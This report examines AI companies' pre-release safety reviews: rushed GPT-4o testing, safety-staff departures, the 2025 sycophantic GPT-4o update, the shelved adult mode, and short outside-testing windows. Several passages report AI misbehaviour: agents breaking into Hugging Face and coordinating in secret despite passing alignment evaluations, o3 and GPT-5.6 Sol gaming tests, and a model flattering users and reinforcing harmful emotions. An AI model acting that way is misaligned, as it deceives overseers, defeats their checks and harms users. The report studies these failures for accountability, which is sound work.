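The directors missed ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. Toner testified that she found out from screenshots on Twitter. She was not surprised, because she was used to the directors knowing little about what the company was doing. Willison (2023) quotes an account from The Atlantic that many employees who were not directly involved, including some in safety functions, also did not realise the launch had happened.

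OpenAI's staff seem to have expected little from the launch of ChatGPT. The highest guess in a staff betting pool on its first-week users was 100,000, but it had a million within five days. A few colleagues could have reviewed the model without telling the rest, so the safety staff's ignorance does not show that nobody had reviewed it. Still, people who expect a small "research preview" may see little need to alert reviewers. A rule that depends only on a model's abilities can also miss a product that becomes risky because so many people use it.

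In each of these cases, the people planning a release could decide whether others heard about it in time. They usually have the strongest interest in going ahead, and may sincerely believe that a small test or modest update does not need a review. More rigorous testing by the safety board would not have helped with the India test, because Microsoft had not submitted the model to the board.

A company can make notification less dependent on goodwill by having its systems block each new checkpoint from outside users until the reviewers have recorded their approval. It could also require a written exemption from whoever has the authority to grant one. Murati could then have seen at once whether the legal department had cleared GPT-4 Turbo. The first measure would slow small experiments, and in a partnership it would work only if both companies used it, since a lock on OpenAI's servers would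 not stop Microsoft from deploying a copy on its own.

OpenAI's newer arrangements face the same difficulty. The Safety Advisory Group can assess only the results that staff send it. A committee of directors chaired by Zico Kolter, who testified at the same trial, can halt a release, but only if it knows about the release. McCauley thought stronger internal rules would not be enough. She told the court that OpenAI's failures were a reason for governments to regulate advanced AI more strictly, because leaving such decisions to one chief executive was "very suboptimal".

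## GPT-4o in 2024: a week of testing and the resignations around it

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and speech, on 13 May 2024. It was the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, then about five months old. Critics complained that OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date first and left testers to fit their work into the remaining time, though nobody alleges that the model skipped the required review.

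In July 2024, The Washington Post described the launch in an article that the Sun Journal reprinted. The article's main sources, all anonymous, were three people familiar with the matter and a representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, which was responsible for the catastrophic-risk tests. OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied on the record.

### A party before the tests

Before testing of GPT-4o began, OpenAI invited employees to a launch party at one of its San Francisco offices. "We basically failed at the process," one of three anonymous sources told The Washington Post.

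The preparedness representative said he and his team had planned for a tight schedule. In April, he and company leaders, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, agreed on a fallback. If the tests revealed anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that his team had already tested. A few weeks before the launch, the team began rehearsing the tests. It also booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to analyse the results. The tests then took one week.

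He said a week was enough to complete them, but conceded that the schedule had been "squeezed" and said the team was rethinking its whole approach. Held said OpenAI "didn't cut corners", though she acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. She said the company had carried out extensive internal and external tests and held back some multimedia features for further safety work to meet its commitments to the White House. She said it would allow more time in future.

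Both sides therefore agree that the testing was squeezed into a week. A team representative who was defending the tests had little reason to call them squeezed unless they were. Many employees expected GPT-4o to pass, but they were dismayed that OpenAI had treated its new safety procedure as an afterthought. A safe launch would not have resolved their complaint, because they expected later models to be more dangerous and the same procedure would be needed to catch the danger.

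### What OpenAI said it had tested

OpenAI published GPT-4o's system card on 8 August 2024, almost three months after the launch. The company had tested the model in the four categories of catastrophic risk its framework then covered. It rated GPT-4o "low" for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy, and narrowly "medium" for persuasion. The framework allowed OpenAI to release models rated medium or below.

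According to the card, OpenAI ran these tests throughout the model's development and again in a final sweep before launch. The week of rushed testing was probably that final sweep, because the preparedness representative described having everything ready for "the moment we have the model". If so, the card and the Post's article are compatible. Earlier rounds could have given the team good reason to expect the model to pass, while the version closest to release got the least time.

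Outside red-teamers also tested GPT-4o, from early March until late June. Held's "extensive" testing and the employees' single week can both be accurate because they refer to different work. But the red-teaming continued for more than a month after the model's public release. Much of the later work seems to have concerned the voice features, which OpenAI had not yet released. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* that the company had postponed these features until the autumn because safety tests were continuing, so OpenAI was evidently willing to delay one part of the product.

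The card gives the ratings but omits the length of the final sweep, the staff's objections to it, and how little time the Safety Advisory Group had to question the ratings. The tests were designed to catch catastrophic risks, not problems such as the excessive flattery that followed an update to GPT-4o in April 2025.

### How a launch date shifts the burden of proof

When a company has not set a release date, its leaders can wait for the test results before deciding whether the model is safe enough to release. Once they set a date, the release will go ahead unless somebody intervenes. Unfinished or ambiguous tests no longer delay it, so testers have to find a reason to stop it before that date.

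An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a serious hidden danger. A full round of tests would detect the danger 90% of the time, a rushed round only 50% of the time, and neither produces false alarms. If the tests find nothing, the chance that the danger is present anyway is:

- after a full round, 0.01 / 0.91, or about 1%
- after a rushed round, 0.05 / 0.95, or about 5%

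Suppose also that the company wants this chance to be below 2%. If its leaders ask "Is it safe?", a rushed round of testing can never justify a release, and they have to find more time. If they ask "Is there a reason to stop?", they can release the model after a rushed round that finds no problems. Under this second question, worse testing even makes a release more likely, because the model passes 95% of the time instead of 91%.

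The launch date also makes it harder to object. A tester who wants another week must justify disrupting everyone's launch plans, usually on the basis of only a suspicion, because the evidence would have to come from that extra week of testing.

OpenAI's fallback plan was a sensible response to part of this problem. With a tested version in reserve, leaders could have rejected the newest one and still released on schedule. But as the representative described it, the plan depended on the tests finding something alarming. He did not mention what would happen if the results were unclear or if the Safety Advisory Group wanted more time to read them.

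Deadlines have some value too, since testing could otherwise continue indefinitely. A known date also gave the preparedness team a reason to rehearse and to book evaluators early. A company could keep these benefits by setting a provisional date and confirming it only after the reviewers have finished.

### What Jan Leike said when he left

Jan Leike resigned within days of the launch. He and Ilya Sutskever had led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems much more capable than people. Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (The Verge, *OpenAI researcher resigns, claiming safety has taken ‘a backseat to shiny products’*). According to 金融界's *OpenAI安全系统负责人海德克即将离职* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by Business Insider, Leike had long disagreed with OpenAI's leadership and had finally reached breaking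 point. He wanted the company to put more resources into preparing for future models.

Leike did not describe his resignation as a protest against the GPT-4o tests, despite the timing. His complaint was about the company's priorities over several years, and his team was separate from the one that tested GPT-4o. The rushed week fits his description of OpenAI, but it is not known to have caused his resignation.

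Sutskever's departure, which OpenAI announced the day after the launch, is even weaker evidence. He had voted to dismiss Sam Altman the previous November and had stayed away from the office since Altman's return. When he left, he praised OpenAI's progress and did not criticise its testing.

William Saunders, the former employee who complained most directly about rushed tests, resigned as a research engineer in February 2024, before GPT-4o came out. He later said on a podcast that he had noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. According to The Decoder, he also said he had not wanted to end up working on "the Titanic of AI". His account supports the claim that the GPT-4o schedule was part of a pattern, although he did not see that launch from the inside.

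### Later departures

By August 2024, several more safety researchers had left OpenAI. The company told Fortune (2024) that it was proud of its safety record and considered "rigorous debate" about AI risks crucial. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for very advanced AI, left that October. Fortune (2024) linked his departure to problems over research he wanted to publish, a complaint about independence rather than a particular release.

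Rosie Campbell left soon afterwards. PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity* reported that departing safety staff often cited changes in OpenAI's culture and too little investment in safety. Campbell had a specific complaint about a release, the Bing test in India.

OpenAI lost another group of senior people in the summer of 2026. The most important for pre-release testing was Johannes Heidecke, who had been head of safety systems since 2024 and whose job included the preparedness evaluations. He told staff in July that he was leaving. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reported that OpenAI was merging its safety and research teams under Mia Glaese, its new vice-president of research and safety. Heidecke does not appear to have given a public reason, and his departure alone does not show whether he objected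 to the merger.

OpenAI explained the merger by saying that safety decisions require understanding what models can do, and research decisions require understanding the possible harms. That is reasonable, and testers who work alongside researchers may hear about a new model sooner. But the head of safety systems now reports to someone who is also responsible for research and may have to choose between a tester's request for time and a researcher's schedule.

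Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, had resigned a few days before Heidecke's exit became public, according to Gizmodo. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) also listed among the departures Sandhini Agarwal, a former leader of safety teams, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who had been there less than a year. None of the three is known to have complained about testing or a release when they left.

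The best-known resignation at Anthropic is that of Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI. On 8 September 2026 he wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Associated Press, *'Gambling with our lives'*, 2026). According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Coxon thought the companies' safety work was real but inadequate under competitive pressure. In his view, researchers saw the dangers but carried on because they believed a rival would move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not make such decisions alone.

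Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", as City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported, and pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities. This does not quite answer Coxon's objection that Anthropic was building models too fast, because a company can do that even if it tests every model carefully.

| Who left | When | Main reason given | Complaint about testing or release |
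|---|---|---|---|
| William Saunders, OpenAI | February 2024 | OpenAI had become a product company | Specific: rushed safety work to meet shipping dates |
| Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI | May 2024 | No criticism of OpenAI | None known |
| Jan Leike, OpenAI | May 2024 | Priorities and resources | General: products came before safety |
| Miles Brundage, OpenAI | October 2024 | Freedom to publish research | None known |
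| Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI | July 2026 | None known | None known |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | September 2026 | A race between companies | General: pressure outweighed caution |

People who resign may have reasons to be vague, such as a duty of confidentiality to their former employer, shares in it, or hopes of another job in the industry. *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Coxon told Axios he had left two months before his stock options vested. His willingness to give up money is good evidence that he meant what he said, but it does not make his forecast more accurate.

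OpenAI later lost three more people who had publicly raised safety concerns, this time by firing them. On 1 October 2026, it announced the dismissal of safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information in a case involving an outside evaluation organisation (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*, 2026). The researchers denied dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Balesni said he had been told that he talked too much to outside safety groups, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), an opinion piece by Koch and two other critics of the industry. These statements do not establish who is right.

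### Former staff before the New York City Council

Four days later, three former AI researchers testified at a New York City Council hearing on the risks of AI. The hearing lasted just over ten hours, according to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts* (2026). Coxon came voluntarily. Stan (2026) reported in *'More likely than not that humanity loses control'* that Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, testified remotely under subpoena.

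Coxon told the council that humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI if companies continued on their current path. He also said that AI now wrote most of the code at these companies and that people no longer checked it very carefully.

Kokotajlo's testimony bore most directly on pre-release evaluation. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had "reasonable-looking scores on their alignment evaluations", he said, yet they had coordinated in secret, and OpenAI took days to find out. He had left the company two years before the incident, so he was interpreting it rather than reporting it as an insider. If he was right about the scores, more time with the same tests might not have helped.

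*It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Turner opposed a Google contract with the Pentagon and tried to change the decision before resigning over it. He sent Demis Hassabis, then Google DeepMind's chief executive, 25 pages of proposed contract terms and oversight measures, which Hassabis passed to two senior policy executives. Turner said Google signed the contract before the executives had finished evaluating his proposals, and he left in June 2026. The dispute was not about testing a model, but Turner faced a similar difficulty to the GPT-4o testers because the company did not have to wait for the review.

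The companies also sent representatives to the council, which was considering ten bills, including one to require outside approval of AI systems in the city. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said that developers should not train a model unless they could make an "extremely strong case" that they could keep it under human control (Izaguirre, 2026, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*). Dwyer's standard puts the burden of proof on the company, whereas in practice it had fallen on the testers during the GPT-4o launch.

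### What leaving achieved

The clearest result is publicity. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development. Within days, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI said they agreed that development needed to slow down. Coxon probably influenced the timing of their statements, but he was not the only cause. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had broken into real computer systems, and both had already paused some evaluations.

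Resignations have done less to help the people who still run the tests. After Leike and Sutskever left, OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team and moved its remaining members to other groups. It also reassigned Brundage's staff. No public evidence shows that a safety researcher's resignation stopped or delayed a particular release at OpenAI or Anthropic. Most of those who resigned objected to their company's general direction, so they did not give their employers a specific test to run or a launch to postpone.

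In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that members of a declining organisation can leave or stay and complain, and that those who care most about its quality are often the first to leave, which weakens the complaints of those who remain. Threatening to leave can be more effective than leaving. In November 2023, most of OpenAI's staff threatened to quit, and Altman was back as CEO within days. A lone safety researcher has much less leverage, and loses it by resigning.

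Employees can sometimes voice concerns publicly without leaving. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and added that the company did not yet have a plan for making superintelligent AI safe. He kept his job and his influence over the research, but it is unknown whether he can use that influence to change a release decision.

Employees obtained one promise of more testing time, in 2024, when OpenAI told the Post it would allow it after complaints about a particular launch rather than after a resignation. Two years later, in the memo about Heidecke's departure that WIRED obtained, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the company was training models much faster and that "release cycles have come down greatly in turn".

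## Two ChatGPT disputes over psychological harm

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and withdrew it within days. That October, the company announced an "adult mode" in which ChatGPT would hold erotic conversations, but it shelved the plan five months later. In both cases, people whose job was to judge ChatGPT's effect on its users had doubts, and OpenAI at first went ahead anyway.

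The possible harms were psychological, such as emotional dependence or a worsening mental health crisis. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not cover such harms, so it set no threshold for when the risk was too high.

### How the April update came to flatter users

OpenAI published a detailed account of its mistake a week after the release, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please its users at the expense of honesty or their real interests. Besides complimenting users, the updated ChatGPT validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

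The problem came from how the update was trained. OpenAI improves a model partly by having it answer prompts, scoring the answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also made changes to memory and to the freshness of the training data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

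### What the tests showed and what the testers felt

Engineers made many versions of the update and kept a handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, which give some users a new version and compare their reactions with those of other users. One version, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back every day, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. The two New York Times reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously. HH also did well in OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions and no live users.

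Before a release, experienced staff also spend time talking to the model, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for the check, told the Times that HH had felt off. It did too much to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

OpenAI describes a vaguer warning. It says the hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But OpenAI also acknowledges that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while. Both accounts could be true if the team named the problem on Slack but not in its formal feedback.

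The difference matters because leaders can dismiss a vague feeling more easily than a named fault, especially a fault already discouraged in the Model Spec, OpenAI's published guide to how its models should behave. Employees may remember their warnings as clearer than they were, and a company explaining a mistake has a reason to describe those warnings as vague.

### Why the doubts lost

OpenAI says it had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It released the update, HH, because the users who tried it had responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call". The company has not said who made the final decision. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update.

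OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so the testers had no measurement to compare with the favourable numbers. The company was researching related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on ChatGPT, but had not made that work part of its launch process. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI also tested for invented facts and deception, but it used those results mainly to track progress. It could have had a sycophancy test by then, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

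The numbers were also weaker evidence than they seemed, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up ratings and then used such ratings to help judge it. A model trained this way will tend to get good ratings whether it helps people or flatters them, so the trial could not show whether the testers' complaint was right.

Daily return visits were just as ambiguous. In autumn 2024, OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, the people who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This does not prove that heavy use harmed them, because lonely or distressed people may turn to a chatbot more often. But it was a good reason not to treat frequent use as proof that an update was good for people.

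A small trial also tends to miss rare harms. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose the company gives a new version to 10,000 people while another 10,000 keep the old one, and the new version doubles this rate. The company should expect about 7 cases with the old version and 14 with the new. But if two equally safe versions produced 21 cases between them, the new one would have 14 or more about 9% of the time by chance.

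Popularity is much easier to detect. If 10,000 users each compared one answer from each version and 52% preferred the new one, the result would be four standard errors from an even split, which would almost never happen by chance. In practice, OpenAI would not have seen even the 14 cases, because it was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

OpenAI's leaders had one warning from outside the tests. In March, Sam Altman and others received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, and Altman asked colleagues to look into it. The emails were about earlier versions, but they suggested that some users were responding to ChatGPT in ways an average satisfaction score would not show.

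### A quick withdrawal to a similar model

OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was telling them they were geniuses. When one jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea "has potential". By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

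That previous version, called GG, had come out in March and was also sycophantic. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering. OpenAI did not go back further because GG was better than its predecessors at mathematics, science and coding, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The withdrawal therefore left users with a model that was less obviously flattering but still sycophantic. In August, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking.

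The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The cases suggest that the testers had noticed a mild-looking sign of a serious problem. But the cases do not show how much harm HH did, because it was available for only a few days and a crisis during a conversation may have other causes.

### What OpenAI promised to change

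OpenAI's first statement about the withdrawal was short. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison had criticised it as "relatively thin", but Willison (2025) compared the longer account with a good engineering report on a service failure. In that second account, OpenAI promised several changes:

| Weakness in April 2025 | Promised change |
|---|---|
| Problems with a model's general behaviour did not formally block a launch | Treat hallucination (inventing facts), deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block one |
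| Good numbers outweighed the experts' impressions | Approve behaviour explicitly for each launch, and block on experts' concerns even if user trials look good |
| No launch test measured sycophancy | Add sycophancy tests to the launch process |
| Users had little chance to give detailed feedback beforehand | Sometimes add an "alpha" phase for volunteers |
| Offline tests and user trials missed the problem | Improve both, and test more closely whether models follow the Model Spec |
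| OpenAI did not announce the update in advance or explain it well | Announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations |

OpenAI's most important commitment is to block a launch over experts' concerns, because it addresses the reason HH was released. But OpenAI did not explain how serious a concern must be, who would judge it or whether a tester could appeal. The new sycophancy tests are easier to apply consistently, though they will help only with a fault OpenAI already knows to look for.

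OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reported that more than 170 mental health experts had helped the company reduce undesirable responses by 65–80%. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the child-safety organisation Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, but it remained poor at noticing harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

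In October, however, Turley told all employees that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that included a goal of increasing daily users 5% by the end of the year.

### From a ban on adult content to an adult mode

OpenAI's staff had argued about erotic chatbots before ChatGPT existed. In 2020, the companion app Replika was using OpenAI's technology, and many of its users had fallen in love with their chatbots. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, some users said in online forums that they needed their chatbots to manage depression or suicidal thoughts.

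Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested how the company's model responded to questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. The model sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Krueger and others thought it was risky to let Replika use the model, while some colleagues argued that adults should be free to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content.

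Altman reopened the question in October 2025 by announcing that OpenAI would let verified adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT from December, on the principle that it should "treat adult users like adults". He said the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". Critics of the plan included the investor Mark Cuban and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a campaign group. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman replied by comparing the plan to age limits on films and saying that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world". He said ChatGPT would still refuse to produce content that harmed others and would treat users in a mental health crisis differently from other users.

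Altman's argument has some merit, because most adults who read or write erotica come to no harm, and a company that refuses every legal request that might hurt someone will treat many people as less capable than they are. But unlike a film, a chatbot responds to one person, remembers earlier conversations and is always available. The objectors worried less about explicit words than about what might happen when people became attached to the chatbot.

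### The council's objection

OpenAI announced a council of outside specialists that same month. According to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), the council's members had decades of experience studying how technology affects emotions, motivation and mental health. OpenAI had already consulted many of them informally, including while developing parental controls. It wanted them to advise the company, ask questions and help define healthy interactions with AI, a role that gave them no power to stop a product.

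OpenAI told the Times that it would ask the council how erotica might affect users' well-being. It had already announced the feature and a planned release date, so the council was advising on a public commitment.

The council unanimously objected when OpenAI briefed it on the plan in January 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. Members argued that AI-generated erotica could make users emotionally dependent and that minors would find ways around the age check. One member warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach", referring to people who had taken their own lives after becoming attached to ChatGPT.

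The Decoder reports that the council voted, while Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague* says only that the council asked OpenAI to reconsider the release. A formal vote would have made the disagreement harder to overlook, but it would not have bound the company. OpenAI continued to work on the feature.

### How many minors would get through

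The council was worried about minors, whom OpenAI planned to screen out with software that estimates a user's age from how the person uses ChatGPT. At one point, this software misidentified minors as adults about 12% of the time, according to the Journal's report as summarised in Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. About 100 million teenagers were using ChatGPT each week, so a 12% error rate could have let as many as 12 million of them past the age check, though not all of them would have looked for the feature.

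The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) gives an error rate of about 10% for users in general. That might be a rounded version of the 12% figure or a different measurement. The 12% figure is more useful here because it includes only the mistakes that would expose a minor to erotica.

OpenAI replied that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof. Both may be right, but an error rate that is normal for the industry can still be too high for a particular product. If the company uses the system to give minors extra protection and it misses 12% of them, the other 88% are still better off. But if the company also offers erotica to everyone classified as an adult, the minors it missed are worse off than before.

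OpenAI could reduce these mistakes by treating uncertain users as minors, but it would shut out more adults. If ChatGPT had 700 million adult users a week, a stricter setting that misclassified 5% of them would block 35 million adults until they proved their age another way. OpenAI therefore had to decide how many minors it was willing to expose to spare adults that inconvenience. It has not published a figure it would have accepted.

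The company began introducing the system on ChatGPT consumer plans that January. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes it as a way to protect teenagers and treat adults like adults.

### The dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister

In early January, OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, its vice-president of product policy. Her team developed rules and safeguards for using OpenAI's products, and she had told colleagues that she opposed the adult mode, according to Futurism. The Currency, which carried the opening of the Wall Street Journal's report, says that OpenAI fired her after a leave of absence and told her the reason was sexual discrimination against a male colleague.

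Beiermeister called the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI said she had made valuable contributions and denied that her departure was related to concerns she had raised there. The Journal attributed the details of the dismissal to anonymous sources, but both sides made their statements on the record.

OpenAI fired a senior critic of the plan while it was still preparing the launch, which is suspicious but doesn't establish why she was fired. Neither side has published evidence about the alleged discrimination. Whatever the reason, OpenAI lost an executive who had opposed the plan from inside the company, where she could follow its progress more easily than an outside adviser could.

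### Why OpenAI shelved the plan

OpenAI missed its December date and moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026. In March, the Journal reported that the company hoped to release the feature in about a month. According to Futurism, OpenAI told the newspaper it still believed in treating adults like adults, "but getting the experience right will take more time".

Days later, OpenAI put the plan on hold indefinitely. It told the Financial Times that it wanted to do long-term research on sexually explicit conversations and emotional attachment before deciding on the product. *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, says that some employees had questioned whether the feature fitted OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity. Investors had asked whether it was worth the damage to the company's reputation.

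Engineers had also found it harder than expected to reliably reverse the training that taught OpenAI's models to avoid sexual content. When they used training data that included sexual material, the models also produced scenes of illegal acts, such as incest and bestiality, which were difficult to filter out.

The Next Web suggests that the investors' objection may have decided the matter. Two people told the Financial Times that some investors saw a "relatively small upside" in the feature. OpenAI was also cutting other projects and closed its video app, Sora, the same week. It faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and had just told investors that the lawsuits were among the main risks to its business.

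In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that ChatGPT still restricted erotic content. The adult mode had no launch date then, and OpenAI does not appear to have set one since.

Meanwhile, OpenAI began using age prediction to place users it identified as under 18 in ChatGPT for Teens, a stricter version that avoids romantic language and does not imply that it has feelings (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens*). Common Sense Media tested this version and found that its safeguards did not work as promised (Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*). If OpenAI had released the adult mode, it would have relied on the same approach to age prediction to keep teenagers out.

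### What changed the outcome

OpenAI reversed the April update because users immediately noticed the flattery and complained in public. The Model Behavior team had made much the same complaint before the release, but the users' complaints gave OpenAI evidence it could not dismiss as a matter of taste.

The critics of the adult mode started from a stronger position because they had the support of a unanimous council, a senior executive and other employees, and could cite an alarming error rate. The council's objection may have contributed to the delay, but about two months later OpenAI still intended to launch. OpenAI said it shelved the feature because it needed to study emotional attachment, which closely matches the council's concern. The Journal had made that concern public only days earlier, which probably made the plan harder to defend to investors and staff.

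The two products also differed in commercial value. HH had won its user trial and was expected to increase daily use, which OpenAI badly wanted. By March 2026, the adult mode seemed to carry legal and reputational risks for little gain. OpenAI gave up the product that investors thought was worth less, so the case does not show that the council could have stopped a more valuable one.

A company also cannot count on users to catch this kind of harm after a release. Users spotted the flattery within a weekend because it was annoying, but people who are growing dependent on a chatbot may enjoy it and not want to complain. Taking the model away can hurt them too. OpenAI could replace a model in 24 hours, but users remained attached to the old one, and some felt they had lost a friend when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o.

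## Outside testers: short windows, methodology reviews and assessors inside the company

OpenAI's well-being council could object to the adult mode but could not stop it. The outside organisations that test OpenAI's models for severe risks are in much the same position. They also depend on the company for access to a model, enough time to test it and, usually, permission to publish their findings. In April 2025, people involved in the testing complained that OpenAI was allowing only days for it.

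### From six months to a few days

Eight people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its latest models, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (11 April 2025). Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* reports that testers had spent six months on GPT-4 and found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. Some testers expected to get less than a week with o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI was about to release. One person involved called the hurry "reckless" and blamed the demand for more capable models.

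OpenAI replied that it needed less time for the tests because it had automated some of them, and it did not deny shortening them. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, as The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reported.

Automation saves time on tests that are already designed, but it helps less with dangers nobody has thought of, which people find by exploring the model. Suppose, for illustration, that testers take 60 days on average to find a hidden danger and have the same chance of finding it each day until they do. They would find it within 180 days about 95% of the time, but within seven days only 11% of the time. If automation made the search ten times faster, the seven-day figure would rise to 69%. The search would have to be about 26 times faster to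 match the 180-day figure.

The Financial Times' sources also complained that testers sometimes examined earlier checkpoints instead of the version OpenAI released. A former technical employee called this bad practice, while OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI said that outside assessors of o3 had received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. That answers part of the complaint but leaves open how long the assessors had with the final candidates. Near-identical checkpoints are also only limited reassurance. Two weeks after the article appeared, OpenAI released the GPT-4o update that flattered users, although each of its changes had looked beneficial separately.

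METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, similarly complained that it had little time to test o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, compared with the earlier o1. It expected that more effort would have drawn better performance out of the models, according to a summary of TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR also noticed that o3 tended to manipulate tests in its own favour. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety. METR's statement is stronger evidence than the anonymous complaints because METR put its name to it and risked its working relationship with OpenAI.

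METR had better access a year later, when OpenAI gave it the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's raw reasoning and a "railfree" version (METR, 2026). The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result was still unclear, because the score depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating.

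By then, some testers thought even testing the final checkpoint was too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development, so tests of a finished model could not have caught it. A company's own staff may use a dangerous model for months before its release. The harm it can do in that time depends partly on how well the company monitors it, which outsiders cannot assess by sending the model questions.

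### The review of gpt-oss

In 2025, OpenAI tried another kind of outside check on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. Anyone can download and retrain such a model, and the company cannot recall the copies if a danger emerges later. OpenAI therefore needed to know whether a malicious user could fine-tune the model (train it further on specialised data) to reach the "High" threshold for biological and chemical or cybersecurity capabilities.

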